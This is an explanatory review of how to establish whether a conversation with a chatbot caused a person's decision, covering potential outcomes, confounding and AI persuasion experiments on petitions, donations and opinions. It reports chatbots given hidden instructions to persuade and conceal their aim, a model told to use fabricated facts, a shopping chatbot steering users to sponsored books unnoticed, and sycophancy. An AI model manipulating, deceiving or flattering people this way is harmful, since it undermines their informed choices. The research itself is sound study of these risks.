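# Establishing Whether Conversational AI Caused a Person's Decision

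## What it means for a conversation to cause a decision

People now talk to chatbots, computer programs that converse in ordinary language, before they vote, give money, stop a medicine or leave a job. Researchers, courts and the companies that build chatbots want to know when the conversation caused the decision. For example, a person might talk to a chatbot about nuclear disarmament for a few minutes and sign a petition after the chatbot argues for it. But the person may have intended to sign all along, or may have signed because a friend had sent the link that morning.

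Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested almost exactly this case. They recruited 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom and had AI models try to persuade them to act on one of eight causes, each with a real petition. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. A signature counted only when the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and an email address, and completed the form. Anyone can therefore check whether a participant signed, but it is harder to check what caused them to sign.

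Saying that the chat caused the signature is a counterfactual claim that the same person would not have signed if the conversation had not taken place or had gone differently. If the person would have signed anyway, the chat did not cause the signature, however persuasive the transcript looks.

### One person, two outcomes

Statisticians define two outcomes for each person. Y(1) is what the person does after the chat, and Y(0) is what the same person does without it. If the decision is whether to sign something, a signature counts as 1 and no signature as 0. The effect of the chat on that person is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). It equals 1 if the person signs only because of the chat, −1 if the chat stops the person from signing, and 0 if the person makes the same decision either way. Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, trace this potential-outcomes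 model to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1923.

If a person chatted with an AI and then signed, we observe Y(1), their decision with the chat, but not Y(0), the decision they would have made without it. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Better records do not solve it, because even a complete transcript shows only what happened with the chat. Asking the person does not solve it either, because "I would have signed anyway" is a guess about Y(0), made after the chat may already have influenced them.

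Comparing both conditions in the same person would work if people were like a light switch, Holland's example. The room responds the same way whenever the switch is tested, and an earlier flick doesn't affect a later one. But someone who has heard the case for disarmament cannot go back to not having heard it, so a later week without a conversation is no substitute for Y(0). Putting that week first helps only if nothing else changes in the meantime. In *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, Hernán and Robins (2024) set out the conditions under which such before-and-after designs reveal the effect on an individual, and they judge the absence of carry-over effects implausible for the kinds of treatment they study.

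The two outcomes need not be fixed in advance. An undecided person might have a 70% chance of signing after the chat and a 30% chance without it. The chat's effect is then a change in that person's chances. Hernán and Robins allow for this, and their estimates for a large population are the same either way. For simplicity, the example below treats each person's two outcomes as fixed.

### A hundred people

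Imagine that somebody could see both outcomes for each of 100 people.

| What the person would do | People | Signatures if everyone chats | Signatures if nobody chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign either way | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sign only if they chat | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Sign only if they do not chat | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Never sign | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 25 |

Of 100 people, 45 would sign after chatting and 25 would sign without chatting. The average effect is the difference in mean outcome between people a researcher assigns to a conversation and people assigned to a comparison, which here is 20 percentage points. This is only the net change, and the chat changed what 30 people did. It led 25 people to sign who otherwise would not have, and it led 5 people not to sign who otherwise would have.

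The average effect can be zero even when the effects on individuals are large. Hernán and Robins invent a table of 20 Greek gods and their relatives who may receive a heart transplant. Ten would die if all of them had the operation and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. But the operation would change the outcome for 12 of them, killing six and saving six.

Nor can anyone work out from the totals which mix of people produced them. If the chat puts nobody off signing, 25 people who would sign either way and 20 whom the chat persuades would also produce 45 signatures with the chat and 25 without. At the other extreme, nobody would sign in both cases, 45 would sign only if they chat and 25 only if they don't, so the chat changes what 70 people do. That last mix is far-fetched for a petition, but we know that from common sense and not from the totals.

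A researcher sees only one outcome per person, but randomisation makes that enough to estimate the average effect. If a coin flip decides whether each of 10,000 people, in the same proportions as before, has the chat, about 5,000 will chat and around 2,250 of them will sign. Of the 5,000 or so who do not chat, around 1,250 will sign. The difference between 45% and 25% recovers the 20 points. This works because the coin flip is unrelated to anything about the people, so each group has roughly the same share of committed signers, waverers and refusers. If the researcher had swapped the groups, the expected result would be the same. Hernán and Robins call such groups exchangeable. The signing rate among those who did not chat therefore estimates what the rate in the other group would have been without the chat.

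Randomisation makes the groups only roughly alike. Greenland and Robins point out that it describes the procedure, and even a sound procedure can by chance put more disarmament supporters in one group than the other. Large samples shrink this kind of imbalance. A researcher can also adjust for traits measured before the chat, but adjusting for things measured afterwards is a mistake. If the chat works by making people angry, comparing only people who ended up equally angry removes part of the effect under study, and it can create differences that the chat did not cause.

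Hackenburg and colleagues randomised in this way, comparing a persuasive chat with a chat on a neutral topic. The persuasive chat raised petition-signing by 12.8 percentage points in their first study and by 19.7 points in their second, which used a new sample and new persuasion strategies. Sampling error aside, the second result means that at least 19.7% of participants would sign after the persuasive chat but not after the neutral one. The experiment doesn't show how many more the persuasive chat persuaded to sign, or how many it dissuaded from signing.

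### When people choose for themselves

Outside an experiment, people decide for themselves whether to open the chat, and those who do are not a random sample. Suppose that 50 of the hundred open it. They include all 20 who sign either way, because those people already care about disarmament, as well as 20 of the 25 who sign only if they chat and 10 who never sign. Forty of these 50 sign, or 80%. Among the other 50, only the 5 who sign only if they don't chat will sign, or 10%. A survey would find a gap of 70 points, although the average effect of the chat in this population is 20 points.

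The survey shows confounding, a link between exposure and outcome produced by something that affects both, in this case prior interest in the cause. Greenland and Robins's approach splits the gap into two parts. If the 50 chatters had not chatted, 20 of them, or 40%, would still have signed, so the chat raised signing among them by 40 points. The remaining 30 points are the difference between that 40% and the 10% of non-chatters who signed, and this difference existed before the chats began. The 40-point effect among chatters is also larger than the 20-point effect for the whole population, because the people a chat could persuade were mostly the ones who sought it out.

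Confounding can hide a benefit as well as exaggerate one. In an example from Hernán and Robins, aspirin halves the risk of death over five years, yet people who take it die 1.5 times as often as people who don't, because doctors prescribe it to patients who are already at higher risk. Similarly, if lonely or distressed people use chatbots more than others do, heavy users could fare worse on average even if the chatbots help them.

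Without random assignment, researchers can still compare people who chatted with the AI to people who didn't but who have the same age, politics and prior interest. The comparison is sound if the measured traits cover everything that affects both the choice to chat and the later decision. Nobody can verify that assumption from the data, and a reader who rejects it has reason to reject the estimate.

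### From "it can" to "it did"

An average effect above zero establishes general causation, which means that an exposure can cause an outcome in some people. Specific causation concerns whether the exposure caused the outcome in one particular person, which is usually what a judge, a journalist or a grieving family wants to know. An average does not show this. Of the 45 people in the example who chat and sign, 20 would have signed anyway, but their signatures look the same as the other 25. The relevant quantity is the chance that a person who was exposed and acted would not have acted without the exposure, which statisticians call the probability of necessity. The average effect alone does not determine it.

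Holland drew a related distinction between measuring the effects of causes, where he thought statistics had most to offer, and tracing the causes of effects. A state education director choosing a reading programme for every first-grader needs the average effect. But Holland warned that the average may be irrelevant to a particular person, however carefully it is estimated, because effects differ between people. He noted that it would apply to everybody if the effect were constant. When a decision is yes-or-no, and each person's choice with and without the conversation is fixed, the effect can be constant only if the conversation changes everyone's decision or no one's.

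Researchers can at least check whether effects differ between groups. In exploratory analyses, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the chats' effects on action were concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If the petition-signer already agreed with the petition, that raises both the odds that they would have signed anyway and the odds that a chat could have led them to sign. Prior agreement alone is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the chatbot caused the decision.

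### Persuasion and manipulation

Suppose a chat with an AI caused a person to sign a petition about warheads. The AI might have told the person how many warheads exist and what the petition asks for, or it might have invented a midnight deadline and hinted that the person's children would be ashamed. Both are persuasion, which is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, and the false deadline is a fair example.

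The size of an effect does not show whether a chatbot manipulated people or persuaded them legitimately. In their second study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies, including one based on information about the issue and others based on emotion, anticipated regret or escalating commitment. All eight raised signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. The type of strategy does not show whether it was manipulative either, since an appeal to regret can remind people of something they have good reason to care about, and a stream of facts can be selective or false. Tests of AI models tend to count manipulative tactics separately from their results because a chatbot can change decisions with a good argument or lie without changing any.

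### The user helps to write the treatment

No two people have quite the same conversation with a chatbot, because each person's replies shape what the chatbot writes next. This makes a conversation unlike the tablet in a drug trial, which is the same for everyone in the treatment group. Fresh and Shin (2026) work out how this difference affects the logic of experiments in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*

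The running example is a study of whether civil political talk affects people's attitudes to democratic institutions. The researcher randomly assigns some participants to a polite chatbot and others to a rude one. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both assigned the rude chatbot, which opens both conversations in the same way. The therapist soon steers the exchange towards civility, and the chatbot follows. The troll answers with an insult, and the hostility escalates. Both participants were assigned the same treatment, but a stranger reading the transcripts would never guess it. Whatever led the troll to respond with an insult may also affect the troll's attitude to democracy.

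"The effect of the conversation" could therefore refer to several estimands. An estimand is the exact causal quantity that a study is designed to measure. In the table, E is the average over people, Y is the outcome, and a prime (′) marks the alternative in each comparison.

| Effect of | In symbols | What it compares | Does randomising the chatbot identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | E[Y(z) − Y(z′)] | Being placed with the rude chatbot or with the polite one | Yes |
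| The system's policy | E[Y(π) − Y(π′)] | Deploying one system or another | Yes, if the system stays the same from user to user |
| One message | E[Y(H, a) − Y(H, a′)] | Message a or message a′, after the same history H | No, unless the researcher randomises that message too |
| A feature | E[Y(d) − Y(d′)] | More incivility or less, all else equal | No |
| The whole conversation | E[Y(c) − Y(c′)] | One complete exchange or another | No |

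The effect of assignment is the easiest to estimate. The therapist and the troll both count as members of the rude-chatbot group, whatever happened in their conversations, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the effect of being assigned to that group. Medical statisticians call this an intention-to-treat effect. Estimating it requires the usual assumptions that the experimental conditions are well defined, that one participant's assignment does not alter another's answers, and that everyone had some chance of being assigned each chatbot. Because the therapist's conversation was hardly uncivil, this estimate should not be treated as the effect of an uncivil conversation.

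A policy, in Fresh and Shin's sense, is the rule that turns the conversation so far into the chatbot's next message. It includes the model, its settings and the operator's standing instructions. A further condition for identifying a policy's effect through randomisation is that everyone assigned to that policy gets the same version of it. This condition fails if the developer updates the system partway through the study, or if the system carries over what it learned from earlier users. The policy effect is useful to a company choosing which system to release, but it combines the effects of everything that differs between the policies. The polite policy may also sound more expert and keep people talking longer, so a positive result does not show that politeness caused the effect.

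Opening messages are as easy to randomise as policies, as long as the chatbot speaks first. Later messages are harder to study because they depend on the user's replies. Suppose people who were insulted at the fifth turn end up with less faith in elections, but most of them were people like the troll, who provoked the insult. Their traits influenced their replies, and through the conversation history the chatbot's message, but the same traits also influenced their faith in elections. To treat the difference as the effect of the insult, an analyst has to assume that the next message is as good as random among people with the same history, that it means the same thing to all of them, and that each kind of message sometimes follows that history.

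Fresh and Shin think these assumptions will rarely hold. For example, "I understand your concern about democratic institutions" is sincere after a respectful exchange but sarcastic after a series of dismissive replies. However, their own definition of a policy supports the assumption about the randomness of the next message more than they acknowledge. A chatbot with no other information about its user works only from the text, so two people with word-for-word identical histories have the same chance of receiving any given message next, whatever their characters. The bias returns because hardly any two histories are identical after a few turns. The analyst has to match people on a summary instead, such as "fairly hostile so far", which leaves out some of what distinguishes the troll from other users.

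A cleaner remedy is to randomize during the conversation. For example, the researcher can let the chat run to the fifth turn and then have the software choose at random between a rude reply and a polite one. This identifies the effect of that reply only for the kinds of conversation history after which the researcher intervened.

Some researchers rewrite recorded conversations. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) alters a model's earlier replies, leaves the user's messages unchanged, and measures what follows. The paper acknowledges that a real user might have responded differently to a different reply. This is a serious gap when studying a person's decision. If the model had not insulted a user at turn three, for example, the user might never have written the angry message at turn four.

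Incivility is a feature, meaning something an analyst scores from the finished transcript. A troll's transcript scores high and a therapist's scores low, but the two also differ in length, emotional intensity, personal threat and who took part. To conclude that incivility caused the difference in outcomes, the analyst must assume that everything else that matters is either measured or does not vary with incivility. Randomising single messages does not remove the problem, because a ruder sentence is usually more emotional too. Counting rude turns to get something like a dose has the same problem.

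As a partial solution, Fresh and Shin treat the random assignment as a push towards incivility and estimate the effect of incivility on the people whose conversations the push changed. This estimate covers people like the troll but not people like the therapist. It also requires the strong assumptions that the push affects attitudes only through incivility and that it never makes anyone's conversation more civil. The first assumption is hard to believe, because hostile instructions probably also change how long people stay and how much they say.

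The remaining candidate is the whole conversation as it took place, which is what most people mean when they ask whether "the conversation" changed somebody. Users write part of their conversations, so comparing a troll's transcript with a therapist's means comparing a troll with a therapist. The comparison would be fair only if people ended up in their conversations as if at random. Even the counterfactual is unclear, because giving the troll the therapist's conversation would require making the troll write the therapist's lines.

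For the petition, the 19.7 points measure the effect of giving people a chatbot instructed to persuade them rather than a chatbot with a neutral topic. They do not measure the effect of the one sentence that a signer later remembers as decisive, and adding participants would not change this.

### The choice of comparison

The word "neutral" in that result matters as much as the word "persuade" because, as Holland insisted, the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Hernán and Robins make the same point about aspirin, whose "effect" is undefined until somebody states the dose, the duration and the alternative. A comparison group is the people against whom researchers measure the effect. They may get no chat, a neutral chat, static information or a human adviser. In the earlier example, 45 of the hundred people sign after the chat and 25 sign without it. If 35 would sign after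 reading a leaflet and 45 after talking to a canvasser, the effect of the chat can correctly be given as 20 points compared with no chat, 10 points compared with the leaflet, or zero compared with the canvasser.

Comparing a persuasive conversation with no chat at all measures the effect of everything that comes with the conversation, including the minutes of attention and the fact that something raised the subject. This comparison fits a person who would otherwise have been watching television. A comparison with a neutral chat, which Hackenburg and colleagues used, holds constant the experience of talking to a machine for a few minutes and isolates the effect of the attempt to persuade. A comparison with static information, such as a leaflet, separates the effect of the back-and-forth from that of the content. If the person would have found the same arguments through a search, the static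 comparison is closer to what would have happened without the conversation than the comparison with no chat.

Comparing an AI with human advisers answers a different question, which is whether the AI persuades people better than humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, elite competitive debaters and a professional canvassing firm, and the outcome in the comparison with the canvassers included real donations to charity. The AI did better. This result helps a charity decide between hiring canvassers and using a model, but it doesn't show how many people would have donated without being asked. A tie would have meant that the AI and the humans had the same effect, not that the AI had no effect.

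Sometimes the complaint is about how a chatbot behaved, for instance that it flattered its users. The natural comparison is then with the same chatbot without the flattery, but the user's part in the conversation again complicates this. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows that two ways of comparing a pair of models can give different results. One method gives both models the same user messages, while the other gives each model its own users and lets the conversations develop freely.

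Li's example concerns help with writing emails. Two models each serve 100 users, who all begin with a routine request. Both models succeed on 90% of routine requests, but on difficult ones the newer model succeeds 70% of the time and the older one 30%. The newer model's drafts are more often excellent, and an excellent draft encourages the user to bring a difficult request next. In the second round, the newer model therefore receives 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while the older model receives 10 difficult and 80 routine. The newer model's success rate falls to 72.2%, against 83.3% for the older. Averaged over both rounds, the older model has the higher success rate, 86.65% to 81.1%, even though it is no better on routine requests and worse on difficult ones.

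Both methods are valid, but replaying the same messages measures how the models differ on those messages, while the live trial measures how they differ once each has changed what its users ask for. Li proves that the two rankings must agree when the gap on shared messages is large enough relative to how differently the models change their users' requests and how much the newer model's performance varies across tasks. In a simplified version of Li's model, longer conversations make the estimate more precise when user and chatbot respond only weakly to each other. When they respond strongly, early chance differences grow with each turn, so longer conversations make the comparison noisier.

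## Experiments in which a chatbot tries to persuade

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers give a chatbot a position to argue for and measure how far it moves people towards that position. Until 2026, nearly all of them measured only opinions. Two large studies have since also counted petition signatures and donations, and how well a method changes opinions is a poor predictor of how well it gets people to act.

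### How the experiments work

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 19 AI models to argue about 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses in the United Kingdom. Later studies have largely followed their procedure.

Participants join through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They first rate their agreement with a few statements on one issue, from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each participant to a persuasive chat or a control group. In the persuasive chat, the model receives a hidden instruction that names the position to defend and a strategy for defending it. The participant must stay for at least two exchanges and can continue for up to ten. Afterwards, participants rate the same statements again, and the researchers compare the two groups' average final ratings. In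 some studies, the researchers invite everyone back weeks or months later to rate the statements again.

The opening rating makes the estimate more precise, because much of the variation in people's final answers comes from differences in their opening ones. The experiment still needs a control group. Suppose that people who have a persuasive chat move from 50 to 62 on average, while people who chat about recycling move from 50 to 53. The effect of the persuasive chat is 9 points, not 12, since 3 points would have appeared anyway, perhaps because people answer a little differently the second time.

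### What moves opinions

In the 2025 experiments, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points relative to the control group, while an August 2024 version moved it by 8.6. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. Because both versions were called GPT-4o, anyone using an experiment as evidence about one user's conversation needs to know which version that user had.

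The models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence. This strategy moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling, appeals to the participant's moral values and other techniques from the psychology of persuasion were less effective. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

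When the March version of GPT-4o used the information strategy, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told another model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not detectably more persuasive.

Some participants read a 200-word message written by the same model instead of chatting with it. The chat was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, a gain of about three points in each case. The message alone therefore produced roughly two thirds of the chat's effect.

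Other researchers have found no clear gain from conversation. In American experiments on controversial political issues, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that a chatbot had almost the same effect as a three-minute video of a teacher who supported cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants. In another experiment, on three issues, real campaign adverts lasting 30 to 60 seconds did as well as the chatbot, or slightly better on one of the two measures. The videos in these comparisons were strong, so the results do not show that the chatbot was weak, but they suggest that an existing advert can sometimes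 have the same effect as a chat.

Opinions about famous politicians move less. In December 2025, Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of chatbots that argued for election candidates. In the United States, more than 2,000 people talked to a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and their opinions shifted by a couple of points on a 100-point scale, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot. The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland, and largest among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, a subject most Americans had probably thought about less than Trump.

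### From opinions to actions

The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and decisions separately in the same people, with signing a petition as the decision. The first, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants, and the persuasive chat raised signing by 12.8 points over a neutral chat. The second, in March 2026, had 9,950 participants, some of whom had taken part before, and the increase was 19.7 points. The petitions concerned causes such as voting reform, pig welfare and facial recognition, and the neutral chats covered subjects such as fluoride and recycling.

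The September experiment offered participants other ways to help the organisation behind the petition. They could give it part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and those who had the persuasive chat gave 8p more on average. They could click a screen up to 100 times to raise money, and the persuasive chat added 2.3 clicks. The effect on clicks depended partly on a single petition, about child poverty, and was not statistically significant without it. At the end, participants could redirect the money to a different charity, and those who had the persuasive chat were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it where it was. In March the researchers gave participants 25p to allocate, and the persuasive chat raised the share who chose the petition's sponsor by 6.1 points.

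The researchers tested whether the chats that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The September experiment used 15 versions of the persuasive chat, combining five AI models with three kinds of instruction. For each version, the researchers estimated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Across the eight strategies of the March experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

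These two correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With 15 versions, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value between about −0.47 and 0.55. With eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value between about −0.60 and 0.79. Sampling error in each estimate also pulls the correlation towards zero, and the eight strategies differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing, which leaves little variation to explain. Because the correlations compare versions of the chat rather than individuals, they also do not show whether people who changed their minds were more likely to sign than people who did not.

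The comparison between strategies is more convincing. In September, chats that supplied facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, while chats using randomly drawn strategies raised it by 0.07. But both kinds raised signing by almost the same amount, 12 and 13 points. In March, supplying facts was again among the best strategies for changing opinion, but it ranked last of the eight for signing. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, so the experiments found that information can affect actions, but not that it does so more than other strategies.

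Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. The most effective strategy, which let the model choose freely among all the others, raised it by 23.7 points. Versions of the chat from which people said they had learned more produced larger changes in opinion, with a correlation of 0.87 in September, but did not produce more signatures.

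One explanation is that the effects on opinion came mainly from people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on action came mainly from people who did. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the distinction in politics between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. They checked whether the split arose because supporters had little room to move further up a seven-point scale, and found that this did not account for it. If they are right, a person's opinions before and after a chat are a poor test of whether the chat caused an act, because a conversation can lead someone to sign a petition without changing their beliefs about the issue.

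### AI against expert humans

A chatbot's effect may also be no larger than a skilled person would have had. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the most demanding comparison so far, with 6,923 persuasion targets who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the experiments on opinion, they discussed one of ten British policy issues for a median of 14 minutes. The table gives each group's effect relative to a neutral chat, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

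| Human persuaders | Who they were | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
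| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters still lost to the AI, and they lost again after coaching in which they practised against it and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier chats.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12. The restriction changed length, speed and content together, so this result does not prove that the extra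 claims caused the AI's lead. But across humans and AI, the groups that made more claims also had larger effects, which is consistent with the 2025 experiments.

The last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with a third group that had a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. The share of people who gave anything differed by only 6 percentage points between the AI and canvasser groups, so much of the AI's lead came from donors giving larger amounts.

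The researchers had told this AI to explain what a donation achieves. The petition experiments treated facts about what an individual's action accomplishes as a separate strategy from facts about the issue, such as evidence that a problem is serious. Facts about the issue had the weakest effect on signing, so the finding that information gave no particular advantage in those experiments does not necessarily conflict with the donation result. The donation experiment used only one strategy, so it cannot show whether another would have raised more.

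### How long the effects last

Most of the effect on opinion fades within months, although the studies that went back to their participants differ on how much remains.

| Study | Time since the chat | Effect straight after | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 opinion experiments | 1 month | Set at 100% | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | 5 weeks | 0.36 on a five-point scale | 0.21 |
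| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, opinions | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, donations | About 4.5 months | 21.3p of £1 | None detectable |

Even within one study, how much of the effect lasts depends on the measure. On Chen and colleagues' scale, which averages three questions, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. But in the share of people who supported cheaper tuition, an increase of about 13 percentage points had shrunk to about 5. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* (Petrova, 2025) reports that about a third of the shift in Lin and colleagues' candidate experiments remained weeks later.

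The AI's effects did not fade faster than those of human persuaders. In the follow-up after five to ten months, the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. For donations, the researchers gave people another £1 and detected no remaining effect of either appeal.

Whether this fading matters depends on when the person acts. Participants signed the petitions minutes after the chat, and their signatures remain even if their enthusiasm fades. A conversation can likewise cause an irreversible decision even if its influence would have faded within days. But if someone talks to a chatbot in March and resigns from a job in November, a single chat like the ones in these experiments is a less likely cause. For people who return to a chatbot every day, new conversations may renew the effect before it fades, though none of these follow-ups tested that.

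### Answers that please the researcher

Participants may guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Giving a control group a neutral chat, such as one about recycling, does not remove this effect, because only the people who have just spent ten minutes hearing the case for a policy can easily see which answer would count as success. In the candidate experiments, participants even knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

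*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* replies that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as a wish to please. That argument is reasonable for the 1.9 points that lasted but weaker for the 11 points that disappeared, because forgetting and a wish to please would produce the same decline. The comparison with human debaters is a better defence of the main finding. Participants did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI, so a wish to please should have inflated both results by similar amounts and left the gap between them roughly unchanged.

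An experiment on warning labels provides some indirect evidence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot, presented as outreach from a campaign. Opinions moved 12.6 points among participants who saw no label and 13.1 points among those who saw a label identifying the content as AI-generated. They moved only 6.3 points among the remaining participants, who saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to hide its purpose.

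If people were mainly trying to oblige the researcher, telling them the purpose should have made that easier and increased the shift, but it halved the shift. The test is imperfect, because people have good reason to resist a chatbot once they learn it was instructed to conceal its aim, and some participants may have resisted for show. The study also had no neutral chat for comparison, so each figure is a change between two ratings and may include some drift. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most of the measured persuasion is politeness.

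Measuring real choices also helps, though less than it might seem. Participants who signed a petition agreed to receive emails from the organisation, which is a bigger commitment than moving a slider. But they were invited to sign during a paid study, straight after the chat, so they could have signed just to be helpful.

Shopping gives people a stronger motive to choose what they want. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 frequent readers of e-books each chose a book to keep. When a chatbot actively promoted sponsored books, 61.2% of participants picked one, far more than when the sponsored books only appeared among the top results. Only 17.9% detected the bias, and the others could hardly have chosen a book in order to confirm a bias they hadn't noticed.

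### Dropout

Randomisation makes the groups comparable at the start, but dropout can undo this. If people who find the chatbot annoying close the window before answering, the results from those who remain will make it look more persuasive than it was.

The petition experiments lost too few people for those losses to explain the results. In the September experiment, 412 of the 8,412 people randomised (4.9%) either left or failed an attention check. If this share was the same in every group, and everyone lost after a persuasive chat would have refused to sign while everyone lost after a neutral chat would have signed, the effect would still be about 7 points instead of 12.8. The same extreme assumptions would reduce the March result from 19.7 points to about 15.

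Dropout in the experiments with expert persuaders was about as low, between 3.5% and 5%, but in two of the four experiments it differed between conditions. The researchers recalculated the AI's lead under unfavourable assumptions about the people who dropped out, and the lead remained above zero. In the 2025 opinion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues assumed instead that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and their main findings did not change.

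Far more participants drop out before follow-ups. Chen and colleagues got answers from 3,412 of 5,198 participants after five weeks. In the follow-up to the expert comparison, 2,782 of about 4,050 people rated their opinions again. People returned at similar rates whether they had talked to a human or an AI, and the AI still had the lead after corrections for the missing people. The researchers had registered plans in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up, and an effect of 1.9 points could be erased by a smaller error than one of 12.9.

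### Captive attention

Prolific pays people to have a conversation that most of them would not have started themselves. Chen and colleagues tested how many people would respond to an advert for one. They advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 to anyone who talked to it. The advert reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages. If those conversations had been as effective as the chats in the March petition experiment, they would have produced about 14 extra signatures.

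Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the large experiments, acknowledge that it is unclear whether people would keep up long political discussions with an AI outside a survey. They also observe that their participants stayed for seven exchanges on average, although they needed only two to be paid, so payment alone does not explain the attention they gave.

Low take-up limits how many people a campaign can influence, but it matters much less when asking whether a chatbot influenced a particular person who opened the chat. Volunteers like that person differ from paid participants in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found signs that the Prolific participants were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than the people who came through the advert. On the other hand, someone who brings their own problem to a chatbot may care far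 more about the answer than a participant paid £12 an hour.

### Small acts and chatbots under orders

Participants in these experiments gave only a signature, a few pence they had just received, or some clicks. Hackenburg and colleagues say they do not know whether the effects would extend to decisions with higher stakes, such as vaccination or diet. Their results give some reason for doubt, since the clicking task required the most sustained effort and produced the least secure effect, though one task is not enough to establish a pattern. The 19.7-point effect on petition signing is not a sound estimate of the effect on decisions such as leaving a marriage or stopping a medicine, where people have more to lose and usually more time to reconsider.

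In all the main comparisons, the chatbot was also instructed to persuade. That instruction is part of the treatment, so the experiments measure what a model can do when given that goal. They are the right evidence for cases in which a campaign or a shop deploys a chatbot with hidden instructions. But when someone asks an ordinary assistant for advice, the person chooses the subject, and the assistant may have no position to defend. Answers not written to persuade can still shift opinions, according to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), but these experiments cannot measure by how much.

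## Experiments in which people ask a chatbot for advice

The usual worry about asking an ordinary chatbot for advice is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. A sycophantic chatbot might push people further towards what they were already inclined to do, even if it wasn't instructed to persuade them. To detect this, a researcher needs to know what each person was inclined to do before the chat, and what people with the same inclination do without a chat.

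### Flattery and choices

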